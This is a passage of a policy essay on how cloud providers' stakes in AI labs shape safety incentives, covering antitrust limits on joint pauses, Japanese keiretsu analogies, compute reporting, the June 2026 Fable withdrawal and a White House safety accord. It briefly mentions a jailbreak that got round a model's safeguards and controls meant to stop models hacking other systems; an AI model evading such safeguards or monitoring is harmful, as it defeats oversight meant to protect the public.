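A hypothetical example shows how large the second stake has to be. Labs A and B each have a 50% chance of winning a market worth $1 trillion, and the loser gets nothing. If A cuts its safety work, its chance of winning rises to 60%, but there is a 2% chance of a disaster that wipes out both labs. A's chance of winning without a disaster is then 58.8% (0.98 × 0.6), and B's is 39.2%.

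| Investor's stakes | Expected value before the cut | After the cut | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of A | $50.0 billion | $58.8 billion | +$8.8 billion |
| 10% of A, 5% of B | $75.0 billion | $78.4 billion | +$3.4 billion |
| 10% of each | $100.0 billion | $98.0 billion | −$2.0 billion |

The cut benefits an owner of A alone but not an owner of equal stakes in A and B. Each percentage point of A gains $0.88 billion and each point of B loses $1.08 billion, so an owner of both loses money from the cut only if its stake in B is more than about 81% of its stake in A (0.88 ÷ 1.08). This threshold depends heavily on the chance of disaster. If the chance were 10%, a stake in B only 29% as large as the stake in A would be enough to make the cut unprofitable. If it were 0.1%, the two stakes would have to be almost equal.

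Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and roughly 5% of OpenAI, so its OpenAI stake is about 34% as large as its Anthropic stake. In the 2% case, it would therefore gain if Anthropic cut safety but lose if OpenAI did. Microsoft owns a much larger share of OpenAI than of Anthropic. Nvidia's holdings are probably the closest to an even split, with about 3.5% of OpenAI and two investments in Anthropic, but it sells chips to both labs and earns more when both are racing.

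The example leaves out the damage a disaster could do to an investor's other businesses. An investor with 10% of A and nothing in B gains $8.8 billion from the cut, but a 2% risk of losing $440 billion elsewhere would cancel that gain. Amazon and Google are each worth far more than $440 billion. If an AI disaster could shut down their data centres or bring severe regulation of the whole industry, they have a reason for caution whether or not they hold stakes in two labs, provided their executives believe the risk is real.

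### Caution without a vote

A cloud provider's financial interest in safety changes what a lab does only if the provider can influence the lab. Amazon could lose billions of dollars from a reckless release by OpenAI and still have no vote to stop it. Its preferences matter only in decisions it makes itself, such as whether to provide new capacity or funding. It could refuse to build more data centres for a lab that failed safety tests, but the lab could go to another provider, and Amazon would lose the sale.

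Even without votes, a stake can affect safety incentives when the investor runs a competing lab. Google controls Gemini completely and owns 13.4% of Anthropic. If Gemini were lab A in the example and Anthropic lab B, the cut would gain Google $88 billion through Gemini and lose it about $14 billion through Anthropic. The stake would reduce Google's incentive to make the cut by about a sixth, which would rarely change the decision.

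### A financier that watches for danger

Supporters of Japan's main banks credited them with noticing trouble early because they knew their clients well. A similar argument holds for cloud providers only if they can see what a lab is doing, can recognise a dangerous model, would lose money if it caused harm, and would step in before it did. The evidence that main banks improved their clients' decisions is mixed, and the banks were checking whether borrowers might fail to repay rather than whether their products might hurt other people.

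A provider ordinarily sees a lab's bills and usage figures, which show how much compute the lab is using but not whether its model deceives users. To learn that, the provider needs test results or access to the model. A provider that supplies several labs might also let each learn how far along the others are, which increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race.

Microsoft gained a formal role in safety decisions through the Deployment Safety Board, which it and OpenAI set up to review their most capable models before either company released them. In June 2024 *The New York Times* reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without first getting the board's approval. Microsoft denied this and then confirmed it. The test was small, and a single lapse is weak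 evidence of how the board usually worked. Still, the lapse was by OpenAI's financier, which had its own product to launch.

Providers may be more useful for checking facts about compute. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) argued that AI developers should be able to verify that competitors were following good practice, and recommended that labs measure precisely how much computing power a project uses. A cloud provider could, for instance, help confirm that a lab had stopped a large training run. But Anthropic rents from several providers, so each could vouch for only part of its computing.

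### Expected rescues

A company has less reason to avoid mistakes if it expects someone else to cover the losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Applied to AI, the argument is that a lab's managers expect its investors to rescue it, which would spare the managers much of the loss from an accident, so they will take less care.

Expecting a rescue after an accident could make a lab less careful. If a model caused $20 billion of damage and investors were sure to cover it, the lab would save no money by preventing the accident. But a lab can also need money because it was careful. Suppose a six-month delay for safety tests carries a 10% chance that the lab runs out of cash. Managers may skip the tests to avoid bankruptcy unless they expect investors to fund the delay. A promise to fund safety delays but not accident claims would encourage care, though none of the published funding terms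 described earlier works this way.

No leading lab has needed a rescue, so nobody knows whether managers expect one. Even managers who did would have reasons to be careful, since a rescue would not protect them from prosecution, a ruined reputation or a disaster large enough to harm everyone.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which did not have to put investors first, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

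The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's return to OpenAI was a defeat for safety at the hands of an investor, as people often describe it. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was at least part of the background. The CMA concluded that Microsoft, the investor, had not driven these events. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

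Microsoft's job offer mattered because it made the employees' threat to leave believable. Many companies could have paid them, but Microsoft also had the compute and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much of their work there. If they had all left, the board would have had little left to oversee. An investor can therefore weaken a safety-minded board without any say in who sits on it. Anthropic's trust would face a similar problem if it dismissed a popular chief executive and a cloud provider offered to hire the staff.

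### Competition law and agreements to slow down

If the labs are racing, they could agree to slow down, but American law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. According to Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output "per se", meaning without considering any justification. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

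Felstead thinks most safety cooperation, such as testing one another's models or sharing accident reports, would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. A joint pause is legally riskier because it limits output. He assesses four versions of a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work on certain models when any developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

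| Version | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The labs promise one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor and pauses when its own or another lab's model fails | Lower, but one lab's failure still limits another's output |
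| Legal requirement | A law orders the labs to pause | None |

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a pause needs notification, verification and penalties to work, and that these same features would help prove in court that the labs had made an agreement.

A safety motive may not protect labs from antitrust liability either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat AI differently, since the possible harm is much greater and falls mostly on people who are not customers. But a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and its lawyers would have to recommend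 taking that risk.

Antitrust law may already have discouraged some joint work between AI labs. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing an earlier article by Felstead, told regulators that antitrust concerns may discourage labs from testing each other's unreleased models. Labs also have a commercial reason to keep those models from competitors, so the law is probably not the only obstacle.

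Felstead's 2025 paper suggests several reforms. Congress could extend a 1993 law that guarantees joint research ventures the rule of reason but does not protect limits on output. It could also copy an exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Regulators could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, though Felstead warns that guidance would not stop private lawsuits. In 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public what new guidelines should cover, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include AI safety.

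On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for the industry to slow down and for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety talks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman said on 14 September that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and that OpenAI's policy chief said the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. It also reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging an illegal agreement to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

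The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. This inference is weak because a careful company would also ask for permission before acting. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, since several weeks of joint work could have consisted of sharing test results.

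The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar response from the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

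Antitrust experts whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but were open to official guidance. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks the labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). His view can be reconciled with Felstead's, because Felstead worries mainly about the joint pause.

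### Investors as go-betweens

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each deal with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so one of them could in principle arrange a slowdown that the labs would not risk negotiating directly. This would probably not get around antitrust law. American courts have found that competitors can form an illegal agreement through a company they all deal with, as book publishers did when they raised e-book prices through their contracts with Apple.

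An investor would also be a worse go-between than Felstead's mutual auditor, whose independence is part of its legal defence. A common owner gains when its labs race less, whether that leads to more safety testing or only to higher prices, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it wanted. Existing commercial ties already look bad in this respect, since two of the four companies in the September lawsuit, Google and SpaceXAI, rent compute to a third, Anthropic.

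A safer option is for a provider to decide on its own to require every lab that rents its chips to pass the same safety tests, with each lab's access depending only on its own results. No lab would then be promising to stop because a competitor had failed. But a lab could move to a cloud with looser rules, and if the providers agreed on common rules to prevent this, that would also be an agreement between competitors. A provider that also sells its own models would have to show that it was not using the tests to hold back rivals.

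Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic can discuss safety without owning stakes in one another, since all five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share some safety information. Owning a stake in a lab may give a cloud provider more reason to care about that information, but it does not make an agreement to pause AI development any more lawful.

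### How a study could measure the effect

Google's revenue targets for Anthropic offer a way to test whether funding terms affect safety. When Anthropic is just short of a target near its deadline, releasing a model early could bring forward billions of dollars, whereas the same release after it has passed the target earns only the ordinary revenue. If the funding terms affect safety, Anthropic should spend less time testing models that it finishes when it is just short. Comparing labs that have cloud investors with labs that do not would prove little, because there are few labs and they differ in many other ways.

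A researcher would need the date each model finished training, its release date, its safety test results and any objections from staff. Counting serious incidents in the six months after release would help show whether shorter testing caused harm or the lab had become more efficient. Outsiders cannot do this now, because Anthropic blacked out the targets in its published contracts. The FTC could probably get the targets, since its 2024 orders required companies to explain how the partnerships affected product releases.

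The small number of releases is a bigger obstacle. Suppose testing normally takes 60 days, with a standard deviation of 20 days, and pressure to meet a target shortens it to 50. A researcher would need about 63 releases under pressure and 63 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic has too few major releases for that, so the study would have to include minor updates or other labs with similar funding terms.

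## Leverage between governments and the groups

A government with only a few suppliers to regulate can gain power over a whole industry, or become afraid to punish any of them. Both happened in Japan, where officials steered industry through large banks and manufacturers for decades, then spent much of the 1990s protecting banks they did not dare to close.

### Administrative guidance in Japan

Administrative guidance is a ministry's request that a company has no legal duty to obey. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) used it to ask manufacturers to cut output, postpone investment or merge. The Ministry of Finance guided the banks, and the Bank of Japan told each large bank how much it could increase its lending each quarter. Big manufacturers relied on bank loans, so limits on a few banks affected most of heavy industry.

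Companies usually complied because officials controlled things companies needed, such as import licences, foreign currency and permission to open bank branches. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson describes the best-known refusal in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). During the recession of 1965, MITI asked steelmakers to produce less. Sumitomo Metal rejected its quota, complaining that the formula gave it too little credit for its exports. MITI threatened to license only as much imported coking coal as the company needed to make its quota, and Sumitomo Metal gave way even though it belonged to one of the strongest groups.

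MITI lost other fights. In 1963 and 1964 it wanted a law to let it reorganise whole industries, partly by directing bank loans, but the banks objected and parliament did not pass the bill. In 1969 Mitsubishi Heavy Industries announced a joint venture with Chrysler while MITI was trying to keep American carmakers out. By then Japan had freed much of its trade, so MITI had fewer licences to withhold. Miwa and Ramseyer, the critics of the keiretsu lists, also doubt that ministries could often make companies act against their own interests. They may be right about guidance alone, but MITI's guidance was much stronger when it also controlled a company's coal.

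Following guidance was also risky. In 1980 a Tokyo court convicted oil companies of fixing prices even though MITI had been guiding their industry. A 1993 law barred officials from punishing companies that refused guidance.

### Banks that officials would not close

The Ministry of Finance ran what people called a convoy system, in which it changed regulations only as fast as the weakest bank could keep up. If a bank got into trouble, the ministry asked a stronger one to take it over. This worked as long as few banks were in trouble and the others were profitable enough to help.

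In the 1990s most of Japan's large banks had bad loans at the same time. Closing one would have drawn attention to the losses at the rest, and the deposit insurance fund was far too small to cover them. The Ministry of Finance promised that none of the biggest banks would fail. When the government spent ¥685 billion on failed housing lenders in 1996, voters were so angry that politicians avoided asking for more.

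In November 1997 Hokkaido Takushoku, one of Japan's big banks, failed. So did the brokerage Yamaichi Securities, after its main bank, Fuji, declined to rescue it. The government put about ¥9 trillion of capital into the country's banks over the next two years.

The ministry had many powers over banks throughout this period, but most worked only against healthy ones. Refusing a branch licence was no threat to a bank that was secretly insolvent, and the ministry did not want to close such a bank. Its delay in doing so gave insolvent banks more time to keep lending to failing clients.

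### American pressure on the keiretsu

The United States tried to change the keiretsu from outside through the Structural Impediments Initiative, talks with Japan in 1989 and 1990 about features of each economy that affected trade. The keiretsu were one of six topics concerning Japan's economy. In spring 1989, a few months before the talks began, the American investor T. Boone Pickens became the largest shareholder in Koito, a maker of car lamps, but he could not get a seat on its board. Toyota, Koito's main customer, owned a smaller stake and had its own people on the board.

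Japan promised to enforce its Antimonopoly Act more strictly and to survey the groups regularly. It also raised the penalties for cartels and began requiring investors to disclose stakes above 5%. It did not agree to limit cross-shareholdings. The political scientist Leonard Schoppa found that American demands were most successful where many people in Japan wanted the same thing, such as more public works or easier rules for large shops, and least successful on the keiretsu and exclusionary business practices.

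The shareholdings later unwound, but mainly because of losses on bank shares, new accounting rules and bank mergers. The better disclosure may have helped investors and researchers more than it helped American exporters.

### The cloud provider as a regulator's intermediary

Governments already make banks identify their customers, report suspicious payments and freeze some accounts. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed similar duties for compute providers. They would protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, check what customers declare, and cut off those who break the rules.

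Most of the records already exist, because providers need them for billing. To estimate how much compute a customer has used, a provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed the customer used, and the time. Suppose a lab rents 50,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity for 60 days. The lab performs about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which was the reporting threshold in an American executive order of October 2023.

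If the lab splits the work equally between two providers, each sees only half of that amount. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest also watching how fast a customer uses compute, and letting providers share some information with one another. A bigger limitation is that billing records don't show whether a lab ran a safety test or what data it used. To check these, a provider would need the lab's code and data, or chips that can prove one fact about a computation while keeping the rest secret. Such chips were not ready for routine use in 2024.

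American law has since dropped much of this. The 2023 order made labs report their own large training runs. The Commerce Department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have made cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025. That May his administration also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule let providers in many countries obtain more chips if they accepted strict security and reporting requirements.

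The National Law Review concluded that, without the Diffusion Rule, no American export control would restrict renting out computing power as such. But according to Kharon, the department warned providers that they may need a licence if they know that a Chinese company's model is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Customer checks also remain as conditions in individual chip licences, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

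Congress may restore a general power. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of restricted chips through the cloud (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill then went to a Senate committee, and FDD Action was still urging its passage in June (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill is aimed at foreign adversaries and would not make Amazon report on Anthropic or stop an American lab's training run.

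### Reporting on a company one partly owns

A cloud provider that owns part of a lab loses money if it reports the lab. Heim and colleagues warned that such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", and cited Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic as examples of close ties.

Suppose a provider discovers a violation, and reporting it would cut the lab's value by $50 billion and cost the provider $1 billion of profit on compute. A provider with no stake in the lab would lose only the $1 billion, while one with a 14.6% stake would lose another $7.3 billion through its shares. If the government had a one-in-ten chance of discovering a cover-up, the fine would have to exceed ten times the provider's loss to make reporting cheaper than hiding the violation.

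| Provider | Loss from reporting | Fine needed if officials discover 10% of cover-ups | Fine needed if they discover 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in the lab | $1.0 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| 14.6% stake | $8.3 billion | $83 billion | $16.6 billion |

No realistic fine reaches $83 billion, so inspections and rewards for whistleblowers would probably work better than higher penalties. Heim and colleagues recommend both, along with rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

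A provider that competes with the lab may instead have a motive to report it. If Google reported Anthropic for a minor violation, an order against Claude could send customers to Gemini. Officials would then have to check the provider's accusations as well as look for violations it didn't report. Using several cloud providers makes a lab's violations harder to cover up, since every provider that noticed would have to stay quiet, but each provider also sees less of the lab's activity.

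### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 Amazon told the US government about a flaw in a model made by Anthropic, a lab in which it had invested. Anthropic had released the model, Fable 5, on 9 June as a public version of Mythos, whose hacking skills it had considered too dangerous for general release. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials on another matter. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two men spoke the same day.

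At about 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, an Anthropic source told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In the early evening, a Commerce Department letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, and the rule covered its own foreign employees. By 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models for everyone.

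By then Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its report is limited evidence against the fear that an investor will always protect its lab. Amazon's researchers found the problem by testing a model that was already on sale, so the report is little guide to whether Amazon would reveal what only a cloud provider can see. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios, so Amazon's silence might not have protected Anthropic.

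Amazon's motives are also hard to determine. It sells competing models and owns part of OpenAI, which could have gained from Anthropic's trouble. But Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading labs' models. It is unclear whether he expected the government to act as it did. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

Amazon's call was only one of the causes. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, write that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had also approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic had then told them of about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the officials suspected of ties to China.

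An honest report can still lead to a poor decision if officials have no agreed way to judge it. Anthropic said that other models could do the same things. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's findings, thought the response was "way out of line" with them. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for not taking the problem seriously. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce Department official later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

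The Commerce Department used its control over trade as leverage on another matter, as MITI had done with Sumitomo Metal. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the step unprecedented. Although the department did not normally treat renting out computing power as an export, it treated access to a model as one. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought the department's letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic still obeyed within hours, because even a legally weak order can do a lot of damage before a court rules on it.

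The department lifted the controls after about three weeks. DW reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That request was close to Japanese administrative guidance, and OpenAI had good reason to comply after what had happened to Anthropic.

The officials did all this without a cloud provider cutting off anyone's compute. A government can go directly to a lab that runs its own service and obeys orders. The provider's power to cut off compute would matter more if a lab refused or were training a model in secret.

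### The Pentagon and Anthropic's investors

Anthropic had already refused the Defense Department's request for a contract allowing any lawful use of Claude, insisting on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. Toropin (2026) reported that the label could force other government contractors to stop using Claude.

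Much then depended on how broadly contractors read the label. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic would challenge the label in court and argued that it applied only when customers used Claude directly in contracts with the Defense Department (the administration's "Department of War"). Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion about its scope, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. *Tech giants break silence on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon also kept selling Claude for work unrelated to defence.

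The three providers had commercial reasons for this, since they earn fees on Claude and had invested in Anthropic. They complied with the Pentagon's order but gave up no more business than it required. This limited the damage to Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of group loyalty.

All three also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If the government had ordered its contractors to end all business with Anthropic, the three companies would have had to choose between their Pentagon contracts and a major customer. Anthropic could have lost most of its compute and its marketplace sales at the same time. If the courts allowed it, a government could put more pressure on a lab by threatening the lab's suppliers than by cancelling its own purchases.

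### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it sets out for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, and keep it from hacking other systems.
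2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord adds no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly wrote the draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*).

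Two labs signed alongside two of their investors, Google and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Both rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic, and would be two of the most useful intermediaries. The government brought much of the industry together but asked each company to monitor itself, and the four layers do not require cloud providers to report on their customers.

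Voluntary rules can still work if companies expect something worse to follow from breaking them. After June, the signatories knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market in a day. Mascellino notes that the accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, so companies that ignore it could face binding rules later.

The companies also have influence over the officials who would write and enforce such rules. Greg Brockman, who signed the safety pact for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But officials also face opposing pressure from the public. In a September poll cited in the same article, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent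 serious harm.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell who is influencing whom. A June executive order set up a separate, voluntary process for reviewing new models before release. Three months later the government had not published the details, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them. Without knowing the review standard, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat a large donor's model like anyone else's.

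### Whether the companies are too big to fail

A company is too big to fail if officials expect its collapse to do so much damage that they would rather pay to save it. They may also treat it leniently, since a heavy penalty could cause the collapse. The argument that this applies to AI relies on household savings, economic growth and public contracts.

At the end of 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon made up more than a fifth of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index therefore had over $20,000 in these four companies, and would lose over $10,000 if their shares halved. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) points out that people who own no shares could also be hurt.

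Falling share prices alone have rarely led to rescues. The American government let most internet companies fail after 2000, although investors lost trillions of dollars. It rescued banks in 2008 because their failure threatened deposits, payments and credit to everyone else. An AI crash would look more like 2008 if the losses fell on lenders, so the growth of AI borrowing affects the chance of a rescue more than the size of anyone's shareholding does.

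The American economy depends heavily on AI spending, but the extent is easy to overstate. Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would probably have encouraged other spending. Much of the equipment was also imported, and imports do not add to American output. A sudden stop in AI spending would still hurt the economy, because other spending would take time to replace it.

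Public contracts give AI labs limited protection from the government. The administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude and managed without it. It later forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, only weeks after investors had valued the company at $965 billion. So far, a lab's size has not shielded it from such action. No official has tried anything similar with Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services, which many agencies use to run their ordinary systems. Agencies would find it much harder to stop using those services, so the cloud providers are more likely to be too big to fail than the labs they invest in.

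In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it easier to finance chips. She withdrew the remark after criticism, and Sam Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five leading labs, so others would take the place of one that failed.

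Sacks's argument is good if a single lab fails because of its own mistakes. It is weaker if customers buy less AI than expected, since the other labs would be in trouble at the same time and their shared suppliers would be losing money on all of them. Promises made before a crisis are also a poor guide to what a government will do. Japan's finance ministry promised to save its largest banks and let one fail, and a government that has promised not to rescue companies could change its mind just as easily. The American government has already taken a 10% stake in Intel, which suggests it has no firm objection to owning part of a technology company.

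Officials could protect a lab's customers without saving its investors. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its models and the data centres it rents would still exist, and a court could let it keep operating while its creditors negotiated. The government might have to lend enough to keep Claude running for a few months for hospitals and other essential users. Shareholders, including Amazon and Google, could still lose their entire investment. Agreeing on such a plan before a crisis would make it easier for officials to punish a lab, because they would no longer have to choose between leniency and a sudden shutdown.
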